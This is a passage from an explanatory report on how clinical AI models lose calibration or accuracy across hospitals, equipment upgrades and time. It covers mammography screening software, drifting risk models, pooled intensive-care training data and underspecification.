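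| Rise in every score | Healthy women flagged | Women with cancer flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 992 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 1,499 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2,155 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 2,951 | 77 |

The AUROC is 0.95 in every row because the women's scores stay in the same order. In the bottom row, which resembles what happened in Grampian, the software finds nine more cancers than before but also raises nearly 2,000 more false alarms. If scores had fallen instead, recalls would have dropped and the software would have missed more cancers, which is more dangerous and harder to notice.

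To correct the problem in Grampian, Kheiron set a threshold of 0.2712 for examinations from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those after it. The researchers compared the results on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them. The screening service had found 303 cancers in these examinations.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found (of 303) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
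| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the upgrade | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

Recalibration avoided about 16,000 recalls, but Mia detected 21 fewer cancers. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. A recall rate of 13.0% is still too high for unsupervised use, since the British limit for two readers with arbitration is 9%. Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside human readers.

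Resetting a threshold requires confirmed cancer cases, though not retraining the model. Kheiron first received 200 cases, and a service with Grampian's cancer rate would need about 25,000 examinations to collect that many. Kheiron then needed 35 more from after the upgrade. Algorithms can automatically correct for some equipment shifts, but the researchers doubted that many screening centres had the data or expertise to set thresholds well on their own.

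### The same problem with another product

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in another product, Google's mammography system. In the study's first test, on past examinations of 115,973 women from five British screening services, the system found more cancers than the first human reader but had slightly lower specificity. Its recall rate was 6.3% on the older Hologic machines and 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian.

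The researchers then ran the system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without showing its results to the mammogram readers. They had set its thresholds using data from around 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After they raised the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier test.

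Newer machines were probably only part of the reason. Kelly and colleagues point out that human readers had also become more cautious about recalling women since 2016, and that the share of women with cancer differed between the two periods. Even so, as in Grampian, the ranking was stable but the threshold was unsuitable.

British screening services vary enough for this to matter elsewhere. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the national programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and X-ray doses, but did not measure how these affect AI. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) found that higher X-ray exposure lowered the specificity of a combination of AI models but had no significant effect on radiologists. A service therefore cannot rely on its radiologists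 to notice a change that affects the software. In November 2026 England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its 30 sites should include much of this variety.

### Germany's PRAIM study

Mammography software has also worked well at scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used machines from five manufacturers, and 119 radiologists took part.

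The product, a CE-certified system called Vara MG, tags the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it has a "safety net", an alert that appears only if the radiologist has judged the examination to be clear and prompts them to look again at a marked area. The software gives no advice on the examinations in between.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses.

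Those detection rates are estimates that include a substantial correction. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations that it had already tagged as normal. The group read with AI therefore contained fewer suspicious examinations. The raw rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, an increase of about 8%. To correct for the difference between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to comparable examinations by the same readers. Several checks supported their method, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

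The figures on how often the software gave advice need no such correction. The company had set its thresholds on earlier data representative of German screening, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. The thresholds therefore transferred well on average across the 12 sites, though they may have transferred poorly at some of them.

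### Sweden's MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI, so radiologists did not choose their own cases. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

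Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not automatically good. Counting interval cancers is a better test, because they include cancers that screening missed and tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover two years of follow-up.

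| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant.

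PRAIM cannot yet provide the same evidence, because its researchers still had to follow the women for two to three years to count interval cancers. But it covered more sites and more types of machine than most studies of its kind, so it is the more relevant of the two for judging whether good results will transfer to another hospital.

### What the successful programmes did differently

These results can't fairly be compared directly with Mia's. The Scottish researchers and Lee and colleagues measured what the software would have done alone, whereas PRAIM and MASAI measured radiologists working with software. In PRAIM, radiologists dismissed more than half of the safety-net alerts they saw, and in the AI group they found 20 cancers among examinations the software had tagged as normal. If radiologists had made the final decision, Mia's badly set threshold might have caused extra work instead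 of thousands of unnecessary recalls.

How much the human readers contributed is only partly known. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. This suggests that having radiologists read those examinations added little, but the calculation was made afterwards, for software whose thresholds were working. Neither PRAIM nor MASAI had a group read by AI alone, and neither tested whether radiologists can compensate for a bad threshold. Radiologists might start to ignore the software if it flagged half of all women.

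Good images are another plausible explanation. German screening follows a binding national guideline that specifies the views to take, while the Thai nurses worked in whatever room they had. The best comparison is between two cities in the study of American veterans. In Atlanta, staff routinely dilated patients' pupils, and technicians had extensive training and retook poor photographs. Only 2.5% of visits there produced ungradable images, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, where staff did not routinely dilate pupils. The algorithms also performed better overall in Atlanta. However, the comparison was observational, and the patients differed too. Nearly half of those in Atlanta were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle, and retinal pigmentation can affect photographs. Ordinary quality control also doesn't prevent every failure, since all of the Scottish machines met the health service's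 standards.

Local threshold setting is the explanation with the strongest support. When researchers in Grampian changed only the thresholds, on the same examinations, recalls fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. The London results also support this explanation, although different women were screened before and after the change. PRAIM used thresholds based on German data from the start but had no comparison group with thresholds from elsewhere, so its success is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it.

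The Swedish programme also had some local evidence beforehand. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* had tested an earlier version of the same software on past mammograms of 461 women from four sites in southern Sweden. The software adjusts image brightness to remove differences between manufacturers. This may have made its scores more stable, but the trial did not compare it with a version without this step.

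In PRAIM, the company trained radiologists before they used the software, monitored its output during use and updated the AI models three times. Any of these could have helped, but the study cannot separate their effects because every site had all three. A hospital that buys the same software without the monitoring may not get the same results.

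## Models that stayed in the same hospital while the years passed

The data a model receives can change even when the model stays in the same hospital, as the software upgrade to Grampian's breast X-ray machines showed. Local validation before use addresses differences between hospitals, but it covers only the period in which the hospital collected its test data. To measure the effect of time alone, researchers train a model on a health system's earlier patients and test it on later ones, or track an unaltered model in use.

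### Kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) took the first approach in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that some patients develop during a hospital stay. They trained several types of model on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals from 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012.

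Van Calster and colleagues report that the models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk. The share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% at the end would have forecast about a quarter more cases than occurred. The real gap may have been wider, because the patients were also getting older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, changes that might have been expected to make kidney injury more common.

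Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compares seven types of model on VA admissions. All seven lost calibration over time, but neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) lost less than regressions did.

EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the formula predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died, or nearly three predicted deaths for each one that occurred. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a steady decline.

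The predicted death rate rose while the actual rate fell. The researchers suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate. If that meant operating on frailer patients, their frailty would have raised the predicted rate, but the formula did not account for the better care.

This also suggests why a model can still rank patients well by risk after its calibration has worsened. Better care lowers the risk of nearly everyone who has the operation, but a frail 80-year-old is still more likely to die than a fit 50-year-old.

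*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 analysis of Polish intensive-care patients, distinguishes level drift, in which the overall risk changes but the relative weight of each predictor stays the same, from structural drift, in which the weights change. Between 2010 and 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death changed significantly, which looks like structural drift. But when the researchers tested a model on later patients, its ranking of patients by risk and its calibration slope remained stable and only the intercept changed, because the changes in the separate associations had partly cancelled out.

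A hospital can repair level drift by adjusting the intercept, whereas structural drift requires fitting the model again.

### A new record system at a Boston hospital

A hospital can replace its software overnight, much faster than medicine changes, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so in 2008. The hospital's intensive-care records make up MIMIC-III, a public database that many research teams use to test their models. To protect patients' privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so most teams cannot tell which patient's stay came first.

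Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the actual calendar years of 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012. They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each test year, they retrained the models on data from all earlier years.

The old record system stored heart rates under the code 211, and the new one stored them under 220045. Staff were still measuring heart rates, but a model that relied on code 211 no longer received any. The same thing happened to laboratory results and other vital signs, 181 codes in all. Nestor and colleagues therefore built a second version of the data, using clinical knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 groups. One group held heart rates from both systems, and another held blood glucose from finger-prick, serum and whole-blood tests.

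The table gives the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later year.

| Model | Fall with the original codes | Fall with clinical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Regrouping the inputs removed most of the loss for three of the four models and less than half of it for the fourth. Since the patients and their outcomes were the same in both columns, most of the loss must have come from the way the hospital filed its measurements. In a second task, which was to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, regrouping reduced the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

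Retraining the models each year on all the records up to that point helped less. Most models using the original codes still did not recover quickly, though one of the neural networks began to recover after about two years of records from the new system. Old records still made up most of the training data, which may be why a later review found that retraining on only the previous year's records gave better protection after this change.

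More data did not help much either. With the clinical groups, a model trained on the first years of records did about as well on future patients as one trained on ten times as much data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to assess whether they have enough data, and this hospital's models had enough almost from the start. They lacked a description of heart rate that would still work after the hospital changed its software.

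Ordinary internal validation would have hidden the problem. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years together, as users of the public database have to, the random forest scored 0.82 with the original codes. When they kept the years in chronological order, it averaged 0.76. With the clinical groups, the figures were 0.86 with the years shuffled and 0.85 in order.

Experts had to make the groups, which fit only this database, so another hospital would have to make its own. Two automatic substitutes, one that compressed the data statistically and one that matched the codes' names to a medical dictionary, were less reliable.

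This case is extreme. A hospital that replaced its record system would probably notice that a model had lost nearly all its inputs, but the silent loss of three inputs out of 181 is harder to spot. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting technical errors can sometimes restore performance after a record system is replaced.

### Four systems in use at one Russian organisation

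Davis, Nestor and their colleagues worked with past records, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined four systems that clinicians were using in one large healthcare organisation. During observation periods of 18 to 24 months, nobody changed the models, the definitions of their inputs, their thresholds or their intended use.

System A made 1.24 million predictions of whether an inpatient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, using health records. System B made 410,000 predictions of sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C made 96,000 predictions to support diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D made 68,000 predictions of the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days, using measurements from CT and MRI scans.

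Each cell below gives the figure from validation before deployment, then from the first six months of use, then from the rest of the period.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
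| D: risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four systems were almost perfectly calibrated before deployment. Afterwards, their calibration slopes fell below 1 and their intercepts below 0, which means their predictions had become too extreme and, on average, too high.

In Systems A and B, the calibration slope gave an earlier warning than the AUROC. System A's AUROC in the first six months had a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.82, which overlaps the validation interval of 0.81 to 0.83, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have had little reason to worry. The interval for its calibration slope was 0.82 to 0.94, well below the validation interval of 0.97 to 1.05. Across the four systems, the slope had fallen by an average of 0.08 after three months, while the AUROC had fallen by only 0.01.

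System D had the largest fall in AUROC of the four (0.07) and the smallest fall in calibration slope (0.14). A hospital that had learned from Systems A and B to watch calibration might have concluded that System D had deteriorated least, even though its ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients was declining fastest.

The first drop in each series could reflect the passage of time or the switch from a prepared dataset to live records at deployment. The second drop is better evidence about time, because the measurements before and after it both used live records. Between those measurements, System A's slope fell by another 0.17 and its AUROC by 0.03.

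### The same ranking with more patients over the threshold

To express System A's drift in numbers of patients, suppose that 1,000 inpatients fall into six groups and a ward team reviews everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. The model starts out perfectly calibrated. Its predictions then drift to a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36, as in System A's later period, while the patients' real risks stay the same.

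| Patients | Real risk, and predicted risk at first | Predicted risk after drift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 1% |
| 250 | 6% | 6% |
| 90 | 12% | 15% |
| 60 | 16% | 22% |
| 60 | 30% | 47% |
| 40 | 60% | 84% |

The order of the groups is the same in both columns, so the AUROC is 0.82 before and after the drift. Before the drift, the team reviews the 100 patients in the last two groups. Afterward it reviews 160, because the 60 patients with a real risk of 16% now have a predicted risk of 22%. About 10 of those 60 will need intensive care, so there are roughly five false alarms for each true one among them. A threshold of 20% is meant to allow no more than four.

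The workload has risen by 60%, and the figure that most developers report has not moved.

The errors are also largest where decisions are most serious. Suppose a doctor reserves a drastic treatment for patients with a risk above 40%. The calibrated model would select 40 people, while the drifted model would select 100, most of whom would have an actual risk of 30%.

### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa compared the decline in calibration with two sets of indicators. One described the patients, including their demographics and how often the outcome occurred. The other described the flow of data, including the share of inputs missing when the model ran and how late the data arrived.

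In all four systems, the slope was lower when more inputs were missing. The standardised coefficients for missing inputs were between −0.21 and −0.42, where 0 means no association. The coefficients for demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems and left out each one in turn, the data-flow indicators explained 21% to 28% of the variation in slope and the patient indicators explained 5% to 7%.

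The missing inputs were mostly those that depend on staff working promptly. In Systems A and B, missing values increased most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Suppose nurses start entering blood pressures at the end of a round instead of at the bedside. If a patient's blood pressure drops at noon but the reading isn't entered until 1.30 pm, the model at 12.30 still calculates the risk from a normal reading taken at 8 am. The patients are no different from last year's, and anyone who audits the record the next day will find it complete and accurate.

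Stale inputs would probably lower the calibration slope too. The model still spreads its predictions as widely as was justified when the readings were fresh. If the readings have become less informative, the actual risks of patients with high and low predictions differ less than the predictions do, and the slope falls below 1. The ranking of patients should eventually get worse as well, as it did in Systems A and B after six months. In System D, the strongest association was with changes in which inputs were available, and part of the problem was incomplete extraction of measurements from the scans.

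Changes in patients may have mattered little here because the patients changed little. The rate of transfers to intensive care in System A's data stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which is too little variation to track much. In the veterans' hospitals, the rate of kidney injury fell by a fifth over about a decade, and the overestimates grew as it fell. The two findings are reasonably consistent, because workflow can change within months, while a hospital's patients and the quality of its care usually take years to change.

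These are associations, and two series that both move steadily for two years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis reduces this problem by allowing for a time trend, but it did not model the possibility that staff acted on the predictions and changed the outcomes. System A gave the ward team a list of patients to review and System B sent alerts, while Systems C and D did not interrupt anyone. If staff treat a patient on the list early and prevent a transfer to intensive care, the record will show a high prediction with no event after it. Enough such patients would push the slope below 1 and the intercept below 0, and Systems A and B had the largest falls in both.

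Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem as particularly difficult, because nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care data in which acting on one model's predictions could impair both that model and others that use the same records. A model that saves lives may therefore appear to be deteriorating. Kopanitsa acknowledges this and points out that missing and late inputs are visible before any treatment can affect the outcome, which is one reason to use them for early alarms.

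The study also covers only one organisation, and Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the declines as universal. Because the systems are anonymous, outsiders cannot examine their training data or check whether the best-documented datasets produced the most durable models. Kopanitsa excluded systems that were retrained or given a new threshold during the period. This was necessary to isolate drift, but it leaves out cases in which a hospital noticed a problem and fixed it. The study measured predictions, so it cannot show whether any patient came to harm.

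### How general the pattern is

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) is the best summary of the earlier evidence. It covers 15 studies of clinical models whose data changed over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination worsened in only three of the 12 that measured it. All three used data from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that replaced its record system. The other nine each covered several hospitals, and their discrimination results were stable or unclear.

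The result of 11 out of 11 overstates how common the problem is, because the review included only studies that tried to correct for change over time, and researchers are more likely to try that when they expect a model to decline. The studies also had no agreed threshold for what counts as worsening. The contrast between calibration and discrimination is more trustworthy, because the same selection applies to both.

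*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* shows the same contrast outside hospitals, in a model that predicts severe tooth loss from American survey answers. Between 2016 and 2024, the model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, while the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

However, discrimination can fall even without a new record system. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* tested cardiovascular models on patients from 2000 to 2010, using 1999–2000 as the reference period. Every model's AUROC fell as the time since the reference period increased, with larger drops for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. AUROC fell more for the machine-learning models than for the older formulas, the reverse of what Davis found for calibration. *Evaluation of domain generalization and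 adaptation on improving model robustness* also found that the effect of time depended on the task, with sepsis prediction declining most. Training methods designed to make models robust to such changes brought no substantial improvement.

Some models' performance barely declines. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* reports on a model in Catalonia that predicts which patients with depression will later develop bipolar disorder. Its concordance, a measure similar to the AUROC, was 0.747 for patients from 2010 to 2015 and 0.741 for those from 2016 to 2019.

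The most detailed report of stability comes from two German hospitals. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models at each hospital for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, then tested them on later patients up to 2021. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers suggest that this may be because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values and the other two conditions from diagnosis codes, which are more likely to be affected by changes in coding policy.

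The researchers concluded that the shifts had no effect on the models' clinical usefulness. But at one hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The rise began before the pandemic, and they link it to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations. At the other hospital, records also grew longer but alert rates stayed flat.

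Both statements can be true because the researchers measured usefulness by net benefit, which weighs false alarms against true ones according to the alert threshold. The sepsis threshold at this hospital was about 2.7%, which made one true alert worth about 36 false ones, so 53 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients count for no more than one or two missed cases. A nurse who has to answer those alarms might weigh them differently. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company. The researchers also scored each patient at discharge, when the record is fullest, which tends to make a model look better than it is, as it did with Epic's sepsis alert.

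Decline is therefore common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, makes this point about a much-quoted finding that 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations got worse over time. The review warns against reading the figure as the share of medical tools that will fail, because the combinations came from many fields.

Several years of stable performance are only weak evidence that a model will perform as well the next year. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the VA calculates for more than five million veterans to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Of the veterans in the top tenth of scores in 2016, 18.3% were admitted or died within that period, and the researchers found no significant change up to 2018. After the pandemic began, the figure fell to 14.3%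 for the 2020 scores.

The VA flagged a fixed share of veterans, so the number flagged could not change, and the AUROC stayed stable. Admissions and deaths, however, fell from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. That drop alone would lower the PPV to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in PPV. Kolla and colleagues tried removing the inputs that had shifted most and retraining the model on the 2016 data, but the PPV fell just as much.

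## Experiments on whether better training data transfer better

In most of the cases so far, several things changed at once. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, came with a new label, a new algorithm and a recommendation to train it locally. In an experiment, researchers can change only the training data and see whether the model does better at a hospital that supplied none of the data. They can also hold the data fixed and change something else, to see how much a model's behaviour can vary when the data stay the same.

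### Adding hospitals to the training set

Intensive care suits such experiments because several hospitals have released detailed records to researchers. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) combined four collections of records, from Amsterdam, Switzerland, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the 208 American hospitals pooled in eICU. They converted all four to common definitions, which left 311,400 usable stays, and trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

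A network trained on one collection usually did worse on the others. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney-injury network trained on the Amsterdam collection and tested on eICU. The researchers then trained networks on three collections and tested them on the fourth. For each condition, the table shows which collections had the lowest and highest scores when networks were trained and tested on the same collection.

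| Condition and test collection | AUROC, trained on its own data | AUROC, trained on the other three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 | 0.051 |
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.028 |
| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 | 0.143 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.030 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.029 |

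A loss of about 0.03 is modest, and many hospitals would accept it to avoid training their own model. The Swiss kidney result is much worse, and a developer would have had no reason to expect it from the other three collections.

On average, the pooled networks did roughly as well as the best network trained on a single outside collection, so a developer who pools data doesn't have to guess which hospital most resembles the next customer.

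Pooling also did not fix calibration, and the pooled networks often overestimated risk. The difference in kidney injury rates helps explain this, since the condition occurred in 18.6% of stays in Amsterdam and 37% of stays in the other three collections combined. A network calibrated to the higher rate would predict about twice as many cases in Amsterdam as occurred, even with an AUROC of 0.856.

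Rockenschaub and colleagues show that external validation can hide performance lost in transfer. Their sepsis network trained on eICU data scored about 0.02 higher on Boston patients than on eICU patients. But a network trained in Boston scored more than 0.05 higher than the eICU network on the same patients. Boston's patients were easier to rank, which hid the loss.

Earlier work on eICU alone was more encouraging. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a single model trained across many eICU hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. Testing across many separate hospitals also gave a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that because eICU covers 208 hospitals, the training set almost always includes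 one that resembles the hospital left out. If they are right, the result applies to American hospitals like those in eICU and may not hold for a Swiss one.

Even training on data from many hospitals may not make a model transfer well when the outcome it predicts depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models were developed on data from many institutions and performed excellently on a separate dataset of the same kind, but much worse at one new hospital. Models built by the same method from that hospital's own records performed very well. The original models probably transferred poorly because a child's move to intensive care depends on free beds, nursing capacity and local protocols as well as on the illness.

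### What outside data are worth to a hospital

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) examines when a hospital benefits from other hospitals' data, using nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China that cover 400,000 patients. It found that a hospital with data on very few of its own patients should use a model trained on other hospitals' data as it is. With more patients, the hospital should refit that model to them. With enough, it should train on its own patients alone, because the outside data no longer add anything.

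Other recent studies fit this pattern. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports that first training a network on pooled records helped at a new source, particularly when the local dataset had fewer than 5,000 examples. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which used data from a European university hospital and the Boston records, found outside data or models useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable.

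Londschien and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb from *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, which describes a large general-purpose network trained on intensive-care records. Quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data. If the rule holds over a wide range, matching a tenfold increase in local records would take a hundred times as much outside data.

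Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding data sources could reduce both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group of patients. They describe a trade-off in which a larger training set reduces the effect of chance patterns, but adding a dissimilar hospital makes the data less like the patients the model is for. Suppose a developer has 2,000 records at a distance of 0.1 from the target population and adds 8,000 at a distance of 0.4. If distances average in proportion to the number of records, which real measures do only roughly, the mixture is at a distance of 0.34. In Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, a greater distance raises the upper limit on the model's error. Shen and colleagues propose measuring each hospital's distance from the target population before adding its data.

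*When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second dataset lowered performance for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the hospital where the model would be used. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations, like those that taught the pooled chest X-ray network to recognise hospitals. An assessor who gave credit for every extra hospital would have rated all of these datasets higher.

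Developers keep trying to do without local data because using them is expensive. Three Dutch hospitals use software that estimates the risk of readmission to intensive care, each with a version built on its own records. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes this approach as time-consuming and costly, and notes that smaller hospitals may have too few patients for it.

### Identical data, different random starts

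Training software gives a neural network's weights random starting values and shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed determines both. Developers normally treat the seed as a technicality because networks trained with different seeds score nearly the same on held-out patients.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether such networks are interchangeable. They trained sets of networks on the same data by the same procedure, changing only the seed, and confirmed that the networks performed similarly on ordinary held-out data. They then gave the networks "stress tests", in which the data differed in a way that might happen in practice.

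One set of networks graded diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs. Its stress test used a type of camera missing from the training data, and the networks' scores varied much more on that test than on the ordinary one. Another set classified skin conditions from photographs. Networks with similar overall accuracy differed more on particular skin types. Some of that extra variation may be chance, since each skin type has fewer test patients than the whole test set, but accuracy for a patient with one of those skin types would still depend on the seed.

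The third medical example used American veterans' records to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers altered the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory orders in the test data while leaving the patient's kidneys, so to speak, alone. Some predictions crossed the alert threshold as a result, and how many did so depended on the seed. So the networks had come to rely on hospital routine to different degrees. (This is a test of the hour of the day, so it adds nothing to the evidence on drift over years.)

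D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where one dataset and one training procedure yield many models that test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. This differs from the shortcut in the pneumonia X-rays, where the training data favoured the wrong answer, because here the data are close to neutral and the random seed determines which model results.

### Why many solutions fit the data equally well

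A small invented example shows how the starting values can matter. Suppose a model predicts the severity of an illness from two inputs, the patient's lactate level and the number of laboratory tests that doctors have ordered. True severity depends only on lactate. At the training hospital, however, a protocol ties the number of tests to lactate so strictly that, once both are on the same scale (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), they are equal for every patient. The model is

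predicted severity = a × lactate + b × tests

and at this hospital every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives perfect predictions.

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error. Because the two inputs are always equal, both weights get the same adjustment at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

At another hospital, where the number of tests depends on the ward's routine and is unrelated to lactate, the model's average squared error is 2 × b².

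| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) | Error at the training hospital | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |

The second model does worse at the new hospital than predicting average severity for every patient, which would give an error of 1. No held-out test at the first hospital could distinguish the two models.

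The training data in this example are accurate and complete, and they may represent the first hospital perfectly, but they include no patients for whom the two inputs disagree. A few hundred records from a hospital with a different protocol would push b towards 0, which is probably one reason why broader data sometimes help. Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated, so one solution usually fits real data slightly better than the others. But a large network has millions of weights and many overlapping inputs, and the differences in fit can easily be smaller than the noise in the test.

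D'Amour and colleagues also studied a real version of the example in genetics. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so within one population a researcher can use any of several neighbours as a stand-in for the variant that has the effect. Scores built from different stand-ins performed about equally well among British participants, but their performance varied more among non-British participants because the variants that people tend to inherit together differ between populations.

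### Training against hospital-specific signals

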